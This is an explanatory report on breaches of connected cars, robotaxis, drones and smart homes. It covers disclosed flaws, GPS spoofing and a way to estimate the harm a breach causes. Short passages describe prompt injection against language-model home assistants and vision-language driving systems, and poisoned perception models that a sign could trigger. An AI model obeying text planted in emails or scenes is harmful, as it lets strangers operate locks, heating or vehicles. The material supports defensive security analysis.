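# Cybersecurity breaches of autonomous vehicles, drones and smart homes, and how much harm they can cause

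## The systems involved, the kinds of breach and how harm is measured

Autonomous vehicles, drones and smart-home devices sense their surroundings, act on them and take some of their instructions over a network. A cybersecurity breach of one of these machines is unauthorised access that lets someone read its data, stop it working or command it. Breaches of ordinary computers mostly cause financial loss and expose private information. A breach of these machines can also injure people or block a street, because they include moving cars, drones that can fall and heaters that get hot.

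Manufacturers and operators usually run their products from shared servers and send them all the same software. A fleet is all the devices that one manufacturer or operator controls, whoever owns them. A shared point of control is an account, server, cryptographic key, update channel or component through which someone can command many devices at once. Most of the concern about large attacks is about these shared points, because an intruder who takes one over does not have to break into the devices one by one.

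### Cars

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, and some models have more than a hundred. Each has a narrow job, such as running the engine, the brakes or the door locks. Internal networks connect them, the most common being the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. Every unit on the bus receives every message and acts on those with labels relevant to it. The original CAN design does not check who sent a message, so a single compromised unit can send messages that the others treat as genuine. Many newer cars have a gateway, a computer that passes only certain messages between networks, but how much protection this gives depends on the model.

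The telematics unit connects the car to the mobile network and, through it, to the backend: the manufacturer's or operator's servers, which store data and send commands to devices. The connection is useful to owners and also gives outsiders a way in from far away, as two researchers showed on a Jeep in 2015. When an owner unlocks a car from a phone, the command takes this route:

1. The app sends a request to the backend.
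2. The backend checks that the account belongs to that car.
3. The backend sends the command over the mobile network to the telematics unit.
4. The telematics unit passes it along the internal network to the unit that works the locks.

A mistake in the second step exposes every car in the fleet, because they all rely on it for protection. The car itself cannot check whether the request came from its owner.

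Over-the-air updates, which deliver new software through the network, follow a similar route. The manufacturer signs the software with a secret key, and the car checks the signature before installing it. Anyone who controls both the signing key and the update channel can change how the cars behave, which is more control than the unlock command gives. The same channel is the quickest way to repair a fleet. In 2015 Tesla fixed flaws in its Model S by patching the cars overnight, while other manufacturers at the time had to call cars into a workshop.

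A robotaxi has all of these parts, plus cameras and other sensors, a computer that drives the car, and a dispatch service that assigns trips. It also depends on remote assistance staff, who advise the car when its software cannot determine how to proceed. If the car cannot continue, it enters a safe stop, often where it is. This protects the passengers, but there is no driver to move the car out of the way.

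### Drones

A small drone stays level because a flight controller, its onboard computer, reads motion sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second. The pilot's commands come over a radio link, which also carries video and flight data back to the ground station. The ground station can be a handheld controller with a screen or a control room that runs a delivery service. The drone relies on satellite navigation, such as GPS, to determine its position.

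Both the radio link and the navigation signal are open to interference. Jamming drowns out the true signal, and most drones respond to a lost link with a preset routine, such as hovering, landing or flying back to the starting point. Spoofing feeds the receiver a false signal, and the drone may then fly to the wrong place while its instruments appear normal. Satellite signals are very faint by the time they arrive, and most civilian receivers do not verify their source. A transmitter on the ground affects only the drones within its range, while an intruder in the backend of a manufacturer or a delivery company is not limited by distance.

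### Homes

A smart home consists of devices such as locks, cameras, thermostats and plugs, and the equipment that connects them. Some devices use low-power radio and need a hub to translate between that radio and the home network. The router connects the home network to the internet and by default blocks connections that start outside. Most devices avoid this block by opening a connection from inside the home to the manufacturer's cloud service, the household version of the backend, and keeping it open. Commands from the owner's phone reach the device through that connection. A well-configured router therefore does little to protect the devices from an intruder who is already in the cloud service.

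Voice and AI assistants give attackers another way to control a smart home. The owner links the assistant to the accounts for the lights, locks and heating, and the assistant turns speech or text into commands. An assistant built on a language model may also read emails, calendar entries and web pages. If it treats a stranger's text in one of these as an instruction from the owner, the stranger can operate devices without a password.

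### Kinds of breach and of harm

An intruder may be able to read a system's data, stop its service or control it, and may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, stealing a copy of a location database does not give the thief control of any car, and a flaw in a command channel may let someone unlock a door without learning who lives there.

Stopping a service is often the easiest attack, because it can require no access to the system. A denial-of-service attack floods a service with traffic until it stops responding, and jamming similarly overwhelms a radio receiver with interference. Neither is a breach in the strict sense, but both can cause the same harm as one, such as the loss of a drone that comes down in a river.

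The harm falls under four headings, each with its own unit:

- injury, in people hurt and how badly
- disruption, in hours lost
- money, including repairs, theft, ransom and lost income
- privacy, in people exposed and the sensitivity of what got out

Combining the four into one total requires putting a price on an injury and on an hour of someone's location history, and people disagree about both. Keeping four separate totals is safer. The kind of breach also does not determine the kind of harm. Location data can help a violent former partner find someone, and a stopped robotaxi can contribute to an injury by delaying an ambulance.

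### How many devices there are

Robotaxis are the smallest group and the easiest to count. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its intermediate goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) looks hard to meet, since Gil (2026, *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*) still put the fleet at roughly 4,000 on 24 November.

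Two Chinese operators publish fleet figures in their stock-exchange filings. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) lists 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports more than 2,300 on 31 October, about 600 of them in the Middle East. Together with Waymo's, the two fleets total just over 9,000 cars.

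杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports that Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had operations or tests in 30 cities and about 34 million kilometres of automated driving in the third quarter, but does not give the number of cars. If each car covered 200 kilometres a day, which is a guess, the service would have needed about 1,800 cars to drive that distance.

For a blocked street, the number of cars in one city matters more than the world total. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg's breakdown of Waymo's fleet by metropolitan area. Dividing cars by service area gives a rough density:

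| Area | Waymo cars | Service area (km²) | Cars per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 | about 2.9 |
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 | about 1.4 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 | about 0.8 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 | about 0.8 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 | about 0.8 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 | about 0.6 |

San Francisco has the most robotaxis, but Los Angeles has about twice as many per square kilometre. These densities are averages over whole service areas. Robotaxis gather where the passengers are, so a busy district at six in the evening will have a far higher density than the average in the table.

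The companies that can command these cars are often not the ones that own them. Outside China, WeRide supplies the driving technology and remote support while local partners pay for the vehicles. Uber plans at least 35,000 robotaxis built by Lucid and driven by Nuro's software, as Gil reports, and up to 50,000 more from Rivian. Each Lucid car could belong to three fleets at once, because different companies are responsible for the vehicle, the driving software and the dispatch. Shared components extend a supplier's reach to ordinary production cars, for which WeRide had delivered more than 100,000 copies of a driver-assistance system by the end of September.

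Connected cars with human drivers far outnumber driverless ones. The analyst firm Berg Insight counted 338.0 million cars with a built-in mobile connection at the end of 2025, and 83 percent of the cars shipped that year had one, according to I-Connect007. Walford (2026) reports in *OEM Connected Cars Total 583.1 Million As Bandwidth Expands* that the firm expects 583.1 million by 2030. A single breach is unlikely to reach all of them because many manufacturers run separate backends, but a large manufacturer's share is still in the millions.

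Counts of drones and household devices are much less precise. Aviation registers omit many light drones and any drone whose owner never registered it, and sales figures for smart plugs include those no longer in use. Millions of drones and billions of household devices worldwide are reasonable order-of-magnitude working figures. The number of devices controlled through a single cloud service would be more useful, but companies seldom publish it.

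### The basic estimate and where it fails

A first estimate of the harm from a breach is a product of three numbers:

total harm ≈ devices reached × share that obey × harm per device

The devices reached are those the intruder can deliver a command to or read data from. Some will not carry out the command because they are offline, run a different software version or have a safeguard that rejects it. Harm per device must be averaged over only the devices that do carry it out. For example, cars that are online and moving are more likely to receive a false stop command than cars in a garage, and they also do more damage when they stop.

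Suppose a false stop command reaches 4,000 robotaxis and three quarters of them stop. If each stopped car delays other people by five hours in total, the disruption is 4,000 × 0.75 × 5 = 15,000 hours. Now suppose someone exploits a different flaw to send an unlock command to a million ordinary cars, half of them unlock, and thieves take $10,000 worth of property from one in every thousand unlocked cars. The average loss is $10 per unlocked car, and the total is $5 million. All these inputs except the 4,000 are invented. The examples show that a breach can be serious in a small fleet with high harm per device or in a huge fleet with low harm per device.

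Errors in the three numbers also multiply, so if each could be wrong by a factor of three, the total could be wrong by a factor of 27. The first number, the size of the fleet, is usually the most reliable because the operator knows it. The share of the fleet that would obey an attacker's commands is often close to a guess until someone tests it.

The larger problem is that the formula treats devices as independent, so in it the thousandth stopped car adds as much harm as the first. The robotaxi stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco showed that this is wrong for cars on the same road. On a one-way street with two lanes, one stopped car leaves a lane open, but two side by side close the street. If each lane of a block has a 5 percent chance of holding a stopped car, independently of the other, both lanes are blocked in one block out of 400. At 10 percent, both are blocked in one out of 100,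 so doubling the number of stopped cars quadruples the number of closed blocks. This growth eventually slows, because another stopped car on a closed street adds little harm.

Timing has a similar effect. Suppose 1,200 cars, roughly Waymo's San Francisco fleet, stop at the same moment and crews can clear 100 an hour. The last car waits 12 hours, the average wait is six, and the cars block streets for a total of 7,200 car-hours. With 600 cars, the total is 1,800 car-hours, a quarter as much. In general, if N cars stop together and crews clear r per hour, the total is about N²/(2r). If the same 1,200 cars stopped evenly over a day, 50 would need help each hour and the crews would keep up.

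Household devices can add up in the same way. A hundred thousand two-kilowatt heaters switched on in the same second put a sudden 200-megawatt load on the power grid, but they are ordinary demand if they are switched on at different times over an evening.

Multiplying the number of devices reached, the share that carry out the attacker's commands and the harm each one does is a reasonable guide to the harm from stolen data, where one person's exposed records barely change the harm to the next person. For anything that shares a road, an airspace or a power line, the product is a starting point that must then be adjusted for density and timing. Analysis of a particular breach naturally starts with tracing which devices it can reach, then moves to estimating how fast it spreads and how much harm it does, and checking the harm estimate against real events. Likelihood comes next, because an attacker's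 interest depends partly on what the breach can do. Containment comes last, because the earlier steps show which of the three factors to reduce.

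## Tracing how one breach reaches many cars

To see how far a breach could go in a fleet of cars, an analyst lists every shared point of control and records how many cars each one reaches and which functions someone can command through it. A good way to build the list is to trace an unlock command backwards from the door lock to the owner's app and write down each stage. The list also includes every system that can create or alter the command, such as the customer login, the websites for staff and dealers, contractors' tools and the update servers. It also includes devices and software that several manufacturers buy from one supplier, even when no server connects them.

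For a typical carmaker the list looks roughly like this:

| Shared point of control | Cars it reaches | What someone can do through it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer login system | every car with an app account | whatever the owner's app offers, such as locating, unlocking and starting |
| Staff or dealer website | often every connected car in a country | the same, plus moving a car to another account |
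| Telematics servers | every connected car of the manufacturer | any command the telematics unit accepts |
| Mobile network | cars on one carrier that accept outside connections | whatever a flaw in the connected unit allows |
| Update servers and signing keys | every car that takes the updates | anything the replaced software controls |
| Supplier's device or component | cars of several makes | depends on what it connects to inside the car |
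| Driving software | every car running that version | steering and braking, if someone can mislead it |

The third column has to come from the manufacturer's command list, because the owner's app may leave out the most dangerous commands. General Motors' OnStar service, for example, can slow down a moving stolen car when the police ask for it. Anyone who takes over a staff account with that power can slow down a moving car, which no customer login allows. Robotaxis also rely on a dispatch service and a remote assistance desk.

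### Entry through the car itself

The earliest experiments started at the far end of this chain, inside the car. In 2010 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego plugged a computer into the internal network of an ordinary production car and used it to disable the brakes and stop the engine, whatever the driver did. In 2011 the same group showed that an attacker does not have to be inside the car, by getting in through mechanics' tools, the CD player, Bluetooth and the mobile connection. This answered the objection that someone who can get inside a car could also cut a brake line.

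In July 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek hacked a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. The Jeep's entertainment system accepted connections over the mobile network without checking who was connecting. Through it, they reached the CAN bus and cut the drive to the wheels. They could also disable the brakes at low speed and turn the steering wheel in reverse. The mobile carrier blocked the connections, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the US to install corrected software, according to Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*.

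The university team had worked on one car at a time. In the Jeep attack, Miller and Valasek used a weakness shared by every car with the same unit, and a network that connected to all of them. The number of cars recalled is an upper limit on how many someone could have reached at one moment, since parked cars are often offline. If cars can connect to one another, a worm could also spread between them.

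### Entry through the backend

Since then, most of the attacks with the widest reach have required no knowledge of cars. Researchers who normally test websites found ordinary flaws in carmakers' websites that gave them access to cars. Around 2022, the security researcher Sam Curry and several others examined more than a dozen car companies. Curry's *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* describes flaws that let the group locate, unlock and start Kia, Honda, Infiniti, Nissan and Acura cars using only the vehicle identification number, which is usually visible through the windscreen. He later estimated that the flaws the group found had put 15.5 million vehicles within reach.

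In June 2024, Curry and four colleagues examined Kia again and found that anyone could register an account on its dealer website. With that account, an attacker could look up an owner's contact details and transfer control of the car to someone else. According to *Hacking Kia*, this took about 30 seconds per car, starting from a licence plate. The owner received no notice, and cancelling the subscription to Kia's connected services did not prevent the attack.

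The flaw covered most Kias made after 2013, but what an intruder could do depended on the model year. According to Curry's list of affected models, an intruder could do no more than locate cars from 2014. Almost all those from 2022 to 2025 also accepted commands to unlock and start, and some gave access to a camera. The share of cars that accept such commands will rise as owners replace old cars with better-connected ones.

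Five months later Curry and Shubham Shah, another web security researcher, got into a Subaru staff website through a faulty password reset and a second login check that did not work. The account they took over gave them access to every connected Subaru in the US, Canada and Japan. Curry explains in *Hacking Subaru* that they could lock, unlock, start and stop the cars, and read a year of location history accurate to five metres. The history for his mother's car contained 1,600 sets of coordinates.

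Curry had tested Subaru's customer app first and found its checks sound. The staff website was easier to break into, and it gave employees very broad access by design. He notes that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up a Californian customer's billing details as part of their normal work, so such a search raises no alarm. Better passwords would not have limited what someone could do with one stolen staff account.

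Attackers can also reach cars through dealers, which are separate companies but often have accounts on the manufacturer's own platform. The security researcher Eaton Zveare found a flaw in one large carmaker's dealer platform that let him create a national administrator account, a level the company reserved for a few corporate users. The abstract of his talk at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference, stresses how tightly dealers' systems are tied to manufacturers' (*Unexpected Connections*, 2025). EVMagz reports that Zveare could track cars, reassign them and unlock their doors, and that the same login opened other dealership tools.

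The latest case involves the customer login. In *Hacking Two Automakers*, published in November, Shah and Curry (2026) describe how they gained the ability to run their own code on the login servers of two unnamed carmakers. They could then sign in as any customer those servers managed and do what the owner's app allows: see the car's location and data, lock and unlock its doors, and start and stop its engine. The servers handled customers in several regions, but Shah and Curry tested the complete attack only on American accounts and cars. Both carmakers used the same commercial login product, but neither could have learned from its own inventory that a second fleet had the same weakness.

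*unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (Shah, 2026), a companion account of one carmaker's Australian systems, distinguishes between two shared systems. An internal staff tool could look up customers and add a second user to an account, but the researchers needed the login system to control a car remotely. Shah also found administrator passwords in code that a public website sent to its visitors. The carmaker had put elaborate filters in front of the login server, and Shah suspects that somebody knew the server was fragile and had a business reason to leave it online.

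These cases come from a few people who are good at testing websites, so they are weak evidence of where most flaws are. Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology counted flaws more broadly, in work that Öz reported in October 2026. They collected 413 car-related software flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database had recorded from January 2022 to September 2024, checked them against other sources, and sorted them by the software affected, the severity and the stage of development at which the mistake arose. External applications, meaning software outside the car, had the largest share at 36.2 percent, or about 150 flaws. Chip systems and embedded software had 23.5 percent and telematics 14.8 percent.

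The Swedish team also analysed the newer records using the method of an earlier study, which covered 2010 to 2019. The share of flaws involving external software had still grown, so the shift is not just a product of new categories. It could partly reflect where researchers have been looking, since the database contains only flaws that somebody found and reported. A flaw listed there also cannot necessarily be exploited remotely. Only 17 relevant flaws from the period appeared in the US government's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited. The figures support putting websites and apps near the top of an inventory, but a carmaker cannot use them to work out what fraction of its cars an intruder could reach.

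An attacker can also do harm without sending any command. Intoxalock makes breath-test locks for drivers who must prove they are sober before starting the car. In March 2026 a cyberattack disrupted the company's servers, and hundreds of drivers across 46 US states could not start their cars even after passing the test, according to daily.dev's *Connected Vehicle Cyberattack Exposes Hidden Risks*, a summary on a news aggregator. The locks relied on the servers to confirm calibration and upload records, and kept cars from starting when the servers failed. An inventory should therefore record what each car does when a shared server fails.

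### One key in two million alarms

Millions of cars can also share a weakness even when no server can command them all at once. In July 2026 researchers at the University of California San Diego disclosed a flaw in KARR alarms, which dealers fit under the dashboard and owners control from a phone over Bluetooth. Every unit used the same secret key, so working it out for one alarm gave access to all of them. The team identified 1.4 million vulnerable cars in its study and later raised the estimate to at least 2.2 million, according to UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers*. Dealers sold most of them in Southern California from 2017 onwards, across brands including Honda, Toyota, Mazda, Ford and Jeep.

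Someone within about five yards could unlock the doors, sound the horn, flash the headlights or stop a parked car from starting. The short range is the main limit on the harm, because a thief can rob cars along a street but not unlock two million at once, as an intruder in a backend might. Many owners don't know they are exposed, because the alarm stays active even when the buyer declines to pay for it.

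Other makers avoided using a shared key. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, found three of the six such products they examined robust. They also found that public databases of Bluetooth signals can show where cars with the devices are, which makes it easier to pick out a particular car. KARR told DeGeurin (2026), in *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*, that it had not seen anyone use the flaw to break into or steal a car.

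The alarm is also much harder to repair than a website:

| Flaw | Cars within reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep entertainment system, 2015 | about 1.4 million recalled | new software in each car |
| Kia dealer website, 2024 | most made after 2013 | on the server, about nine weeks after the report |
| Subaru staff website, 2024 | all connected cars in three countries | on the server, 16 hours after the report |
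| Dealer platform, 2025 | one carmaker's national fleet | on the server, within a week |
| Login servers, 2026 | all accounts on two carmakers' affected servers | on the servers, in about two hours |
| KARR alarm, 2026 | at least 2.2 million | update released 18 months after the report; each owner must install it |

Repairing a server protects every car at once, whereas a repair to the car itself isn't complete until the last owner has installed it. The server repair times understate how long cars were exposed, because they start on the day a researcher reported the flaw and leave out the months or years when an attacker could have found it.

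### From unlocking a car to crashing it

The website flaws let an intruder start a car from another continent, but only by sending commands that the manufacturer had written for owners and staff. None of the commands the researchers reported steers or brakes the car, so the flaws do not show that an intruder could crash it. In most cars, remote start runs the engine but the car will not drive off without a key, and remote stop only ends a remote start. The alarm can block the ignition only when the engine is already off.

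People could still get hurt. A stalker can use location history, and an engine running in a closed garage can fill a house with carbon monoxide. But these injuries happen one car at a time, unlike those caused when a motorway full of cars brakes at once.

To control the engine, brakes or steering, an intruder has to get beyond the menu and change the software inside the car. The altered unit must then be able to send messages to those parts, and the parts must respond while the car is moving at speed. Miller and Valasek managed the first two steps on a Jeep, but only some of the third. The steering responded to their messages only when the car was in reverse, because the parking assistant used it then.

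The best evidence that a backend breach can go this far comes from an audit that the security company Kaspersky presented in October 2025. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes how a flaw in a contractor's public web application led to access to all of one unnamed manufacturer's connected cars. Telematics Wire's *Kaspersky uncovers vehicle telematics flaws that could let hackers take control* lists weak password rules and the lack of a second login check among the other failings. According to ohsem.me (2025), the auditors found passwords that led to the telematics infrastructure, where they discovered a command for sending new software to the cars' telematics units. They used it to send modified software, which gave them access to the CAN bus.

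Kaspersky says that attackers could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while the car was moving. The claim comes from a press release by a company that sells security services, and being able to do this to one car doesn't mean an attacker could do it to a whole fleet on the road. Even so, the audit combined a backend's reach across many cars with access to driving functions, which the other cases did not. The university experiments and the Jeep attack also reached driving functions, but the Kia, Subaru, dealer-platform, login-server and alarm flaws did not, at least in what the researchers demonstrated.

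If a newly reported flaw only lets an intruder send existing commands, the worst outcome is whatever the most harmful command can do. If it lets the intruder replace software in the car, the worst outcome depends on how well the gateway protects the units that control driving from the connected units, which outsiders usually cannot judge.

### Update servers and signing keys

The update system has the widest potential reach in the inventory because it is built to replace the cars' software. An intruder who controlled both the signing key and the update servers could add functions the cars don't already offer and block later updates, including the repair. Tesla's overnight patch in 2015 gives an idea of how quickly a legitimate update can reach a fleet.

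Several precautions may reduce the damage. Manufacturers can use different keys for different units, keep the brake controller out of remote updates, or release software to a few cars before the rest. Many cars install updates only when parked, and some wait for the owner to agree. Manufacturers seldom disclose which of these precautions they take.

The evidence for this path is piecemeal. Kaspersky's audit showed that someone who takes over the telematics infrastructure can deliver modified software to a unit in the car. Automotive IQ's *Quantitative Analysis of Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Native OTA Pipelines for Software-Defined Vehicles*, from a trade publisher, places the greatest risk in the cloud systems that build, sign and distribute updates rather than in the car. Outside the car industry, intruders in 2020 inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network-management software before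 the company signed it, so they did not need to steal the signing key. Thousands of customers installed the result as a genuine update. A carmaker that protects its signing key but builds its software on a poorly protected server is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

Researchers are also trying to prove that update designs are secure. *Towards a formal verification of secure vehicle software updates* (2026) uses mathematical proof to check a vehicle update framework called UniSUF. Such proofs can rule out whole classes of design mistakes, but they generally hold only while the secret keys stay secret, so they offer little help once an attacker has one. A compromised update system belongs at the top of the harm scale for both the number of cars an attacker could reach and the functions they could command, but we can't estimate from this evidence how often one will occur.

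### Attacks on what the car sees

An attacker can also deceive an automated car without breaking into its network, by feeding its sensors false information from the street. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return, so a well-timed false pulse can make the car detect an object that isn't there or miss one that is. In 2025, researchers at Keio University and the University of California, Irvine, showed that this kind of interference works against a moving car running widely used automated-driving software. Earlier demonstrations had mostly taken place under less demanding conditions.

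Small changes to a road sign that a person would ignore can cause a car's camera software to misread the sign or miss it. A separate team, led from Irvine, tested published sign attacks on commercial cars and reported in 2025 that some worked every time against particular functions, but that success across the range of cars was much lower than the original laboratory studies suggested. One reason was that many cars store a sign for a while after detecting it, so a brief error has less effect.

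Attackers could also exploit vision-language models, AI models that process images and text together. Some developers use them to interpret traffic scenes or plan a vehicle's next action, but the models may treat words in the scene as instructions. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and their colleagues showed that printed text placed in view could change the decisions of systems built on these models, both in driving simulations and on a small robotic vehicle. A home assistant can similarly mistake text in a stranger's email for instructions.

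All of these attacks are local. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 robotaxis from one fleet pass an altered sign in a day and 30 percent misread it. All 60 errors would happen at one junction, so the operator would have a good chance of noticing the pattern and rerouting the cars. A breach of the backend could reach all 4,000 or so Waymo cars in the time it takes to send a command. An attacker using signs would have to put them up all over several cities to reach nearly as many.

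The weakness can still be as widespread as the software. Cars that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so an attacker can perfect a sign that fools one car and expect it to fool the others. Uber plans to use Nuro's driving software in tens of thousands of cars, which would put a single family of models on many streets. Differences in cameras, other sensors and map data may keep a sign that fools one car from fooling another, but an operator can find out only by testing.

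An attacker who compromised one supplier could reach many cars at once. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that automated cars rely heavily on open-source packages and on third-party AI models and datasets. The Swedish team found 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code, in 20 open-source projects for cars, and some of the projects shared the same ones. If someone tampered with a model or its training data before a manufacturer adopted it, every car that used the model would have the flaw from the start, and a particular sign could trigger it. The fix would be a retrained model, which the operator would have to test for new mistakes and then send out through the update system. The security of that system therefore affects the cars' perception too.

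## Tracing how one breach reaches many drones

An outside attacker can interfere with a drone in four ways: through the radio link to its pilot, the satellite navigation signal, the software on board, or the servers of its operator or manufacturer. These ways differ in how many drones one attacker can reach.

| Way in | Drones within reach | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | one drone, or all those nearby on the same frequencies | cut off the pilot or, if the link has a flaw, give commands |
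| Satellite navigation | all those nearby that rely on the signal | remove the drone's position or replace it with a false one |
| Onboard software | one drone, or every drone with the same flaw if the attacker can deliver the attack to all of them | anything from a crash to full control |
| Operator's or maker's servers | a whole fleet | read flight data, change missions or replace software |

Jamming, spoofing and takeover give an attacker different degrees of control over a drone, though news reports often call all of them hacking. Jamming only blocks signals the drone uses. Spoofing can push the drone off course without giving the attacker its controls, and a takeover lets the attacker choose what the drone does.

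### The radio link

An attacker can jam a drone's radio link without knowing anything about the drone. Taking over the link is harder, because the drone has to accept the attacker's commands as the pilot's. In Ukraine, both armies now control some drones through a long spool of optical fibre, which leaves no radio link to jam.

Some cheap drones accept commands from unauthorized senders. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) lists earlier demonstrations in which researchers hijacked Wi-Fi links or found control channels with no check on the sender. Research on drones from Holy Stone, a low-cost brand, found unencrypted commands and exposed video streams. As with the KARR car alarms, the hijacker has to be nearby, so only a few drones are within reach at a time.

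Radio signals can also reveal where the pilot is. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, built a tracking signal called DroneID into its drones so that police and airports could find their pilots. Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023), in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI’s DroneID*, decoded the signal with inexpensive equipment and found that it was not encrypted, although DJI had said it was and had only recently withdrawn the claim. The signal contained the positions of the drone, its home point and the pilot. Anyone in range could locate the pilots of all nearby DJI drones without breaking into any device, which is serious for pilots who are soldiers or police officers.

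### The navigation signal

In June 2012 Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, took a team of students to White Sands, New Mexico, to test whether false GPS signals could pull a civilian drone off course. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited them. Their target was a small unmanned helicopter of a type police departments used. It hovered on autopilot at 50 feet (about 15 metres) and had a manual override.

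AIN's *US investigating spoofing* (2012) dates the test to April and reports that the team transmitted from about half a mile away. The false signals first matched the true ones, then overpowered them. The team repeatedly took over the helicopter's navigation, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*. Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000.

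The helicopter could fly without GPS, but this ability was turned off because the test was meant for a drone that relied on GPS, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012). The result therefore applies to drones with no other means of navigation, and a model with a good fallback might have stayed in place. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues later worked out the theory in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014). An attacker captures the aircraft by getting its receiver to follow the false signal, then controls it by using that signal to move it where the attacker wants.

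A drone's satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from differences in the arrival times of signals from several satellites. If all the false signals come from one antenna, those differences are the same everywhere, so every drone that follows them calculates the same position. One transmitter can therefore mislead a whole group but can't easily steer each drone separately. A swarm whose drones exchange positions could detect the false signals because all the drones would report the same position.

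The most famous supposed takeover is still disputed. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone, near Kashmar in north-eastern Iran. Iran announced its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the aircraft and landed it safely. An Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that his colleagues had jammed the drone's communications and then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its base.

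The first Western reports said Iran had shot the drone down. The US government denied Iran's account, and officials blamed a malfunction. President Obama later acknowledged that the aircraft was American, but neither the CIA, which was operating the drone, nor the Department of Defense explained how Iran got it intact, as WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* points out.

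Humphreys's test makes Iran's account more believable, but he spoofed the open civilian GPS signal, and military GPS is encrypted. Iran would have needed the drone to fall back on the civilian signal, or would have needed another method. A drone that lost its link and came down by itself could also have landed mostly intact, so the capture is weak evidence that anyone can steer a military drone by spoofing GPS.

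Similar doubts apply to the current war. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports Lithuania's account of how Russia steers Ukrainian drones into NATO members' territory. Lithuania supports Ukraine and has its own reasons to blame Russia. Jamming alone can also make a drone lose its position and stray over a border, and it may be hard to tell from the wreck whether someone sent it there.

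### The software on board

Schiller and colleagues also looked for flaws in the software of DJI's drones. They studied three models and a remote control, then reproduced their findings on a newer model, the Mavic 3. One of their methods was fuzzing, which tests software by sending it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Since many faults do not make a drone crash or disconnect, the team's program also checked DJI's phone app for unexpected changes, such as a different serial number.

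Researchers found 16 flaws in four of the five DJI devices they tested. Some gave an attacker full control of the device's software, which could allow them to disable its height limits and no-fly zones. An attacker could trigger 14 of the flaws through the operator's phone and bring the drone down in flight. DJI fixed all 16 flaws (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023).

The attacker in this study had either the equipment in hand or control of the phone connected to it, so a stranger on the ground could not have used these flaws to bring down every DJI drone overhead. The phone is the more worrying route because so many owners install the same app. Schiller and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Synacktiv, which criticised an older DJI app for updating itself, allegedly in breach of the rules of Google's app store. DJI replied that the updates helped keep its no-fly zones intact.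 Anyone who took over such an update channel could have reached many phones, and through them the drones.

One critical flaw in the DJI Mini 2's radio chip let altered software pass the check on the manufacturer's signature. The drone's remote control and the Mavic Air 2 use the same chip, though researchers could not confirm the attack on the Mavic Air 2. Two other models had a different chip and were not affected. A manufacturer's market share, about 94 percent of consumer drones for DJI in 2021, therefore overstates how many drones a single flaw can affect.

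Shared software can also let one breach affect more than one brand. Many drone makers build on PX4 or ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots. Both use MAVLink, a common protocol for messages between a drone and its ground station. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) looks for logic flaws in such autopilots, meaning mistakes in what the software decides to do, even when it doesn't crash.

*Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk by security researcher Nick Aleks, who disclosed flaws in MAVLink and described infecting one drone to attack the others in its group or the ground station. The infection can spread because the machines already trust one another. If it reached a ground station that commands a whole group, the attack would extend to every drone in that group. The summary doesn't include a test on a working fleet, so it is unclear how well the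 attack works outside a demonstration.

### Servers and updates

In October 2026, intruders broke into Quantum Systems, a German company whose reconnaissance drones fly for the German armed forces (the Bundeswehr) and the Ukrainian armed forces. They put a malicious file on the server that distributes updates for QBase, the ground software operators use to plan and control flights. According to Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю*, the false update reached servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers. It aroused suspicion because it arrived in an unusual way.

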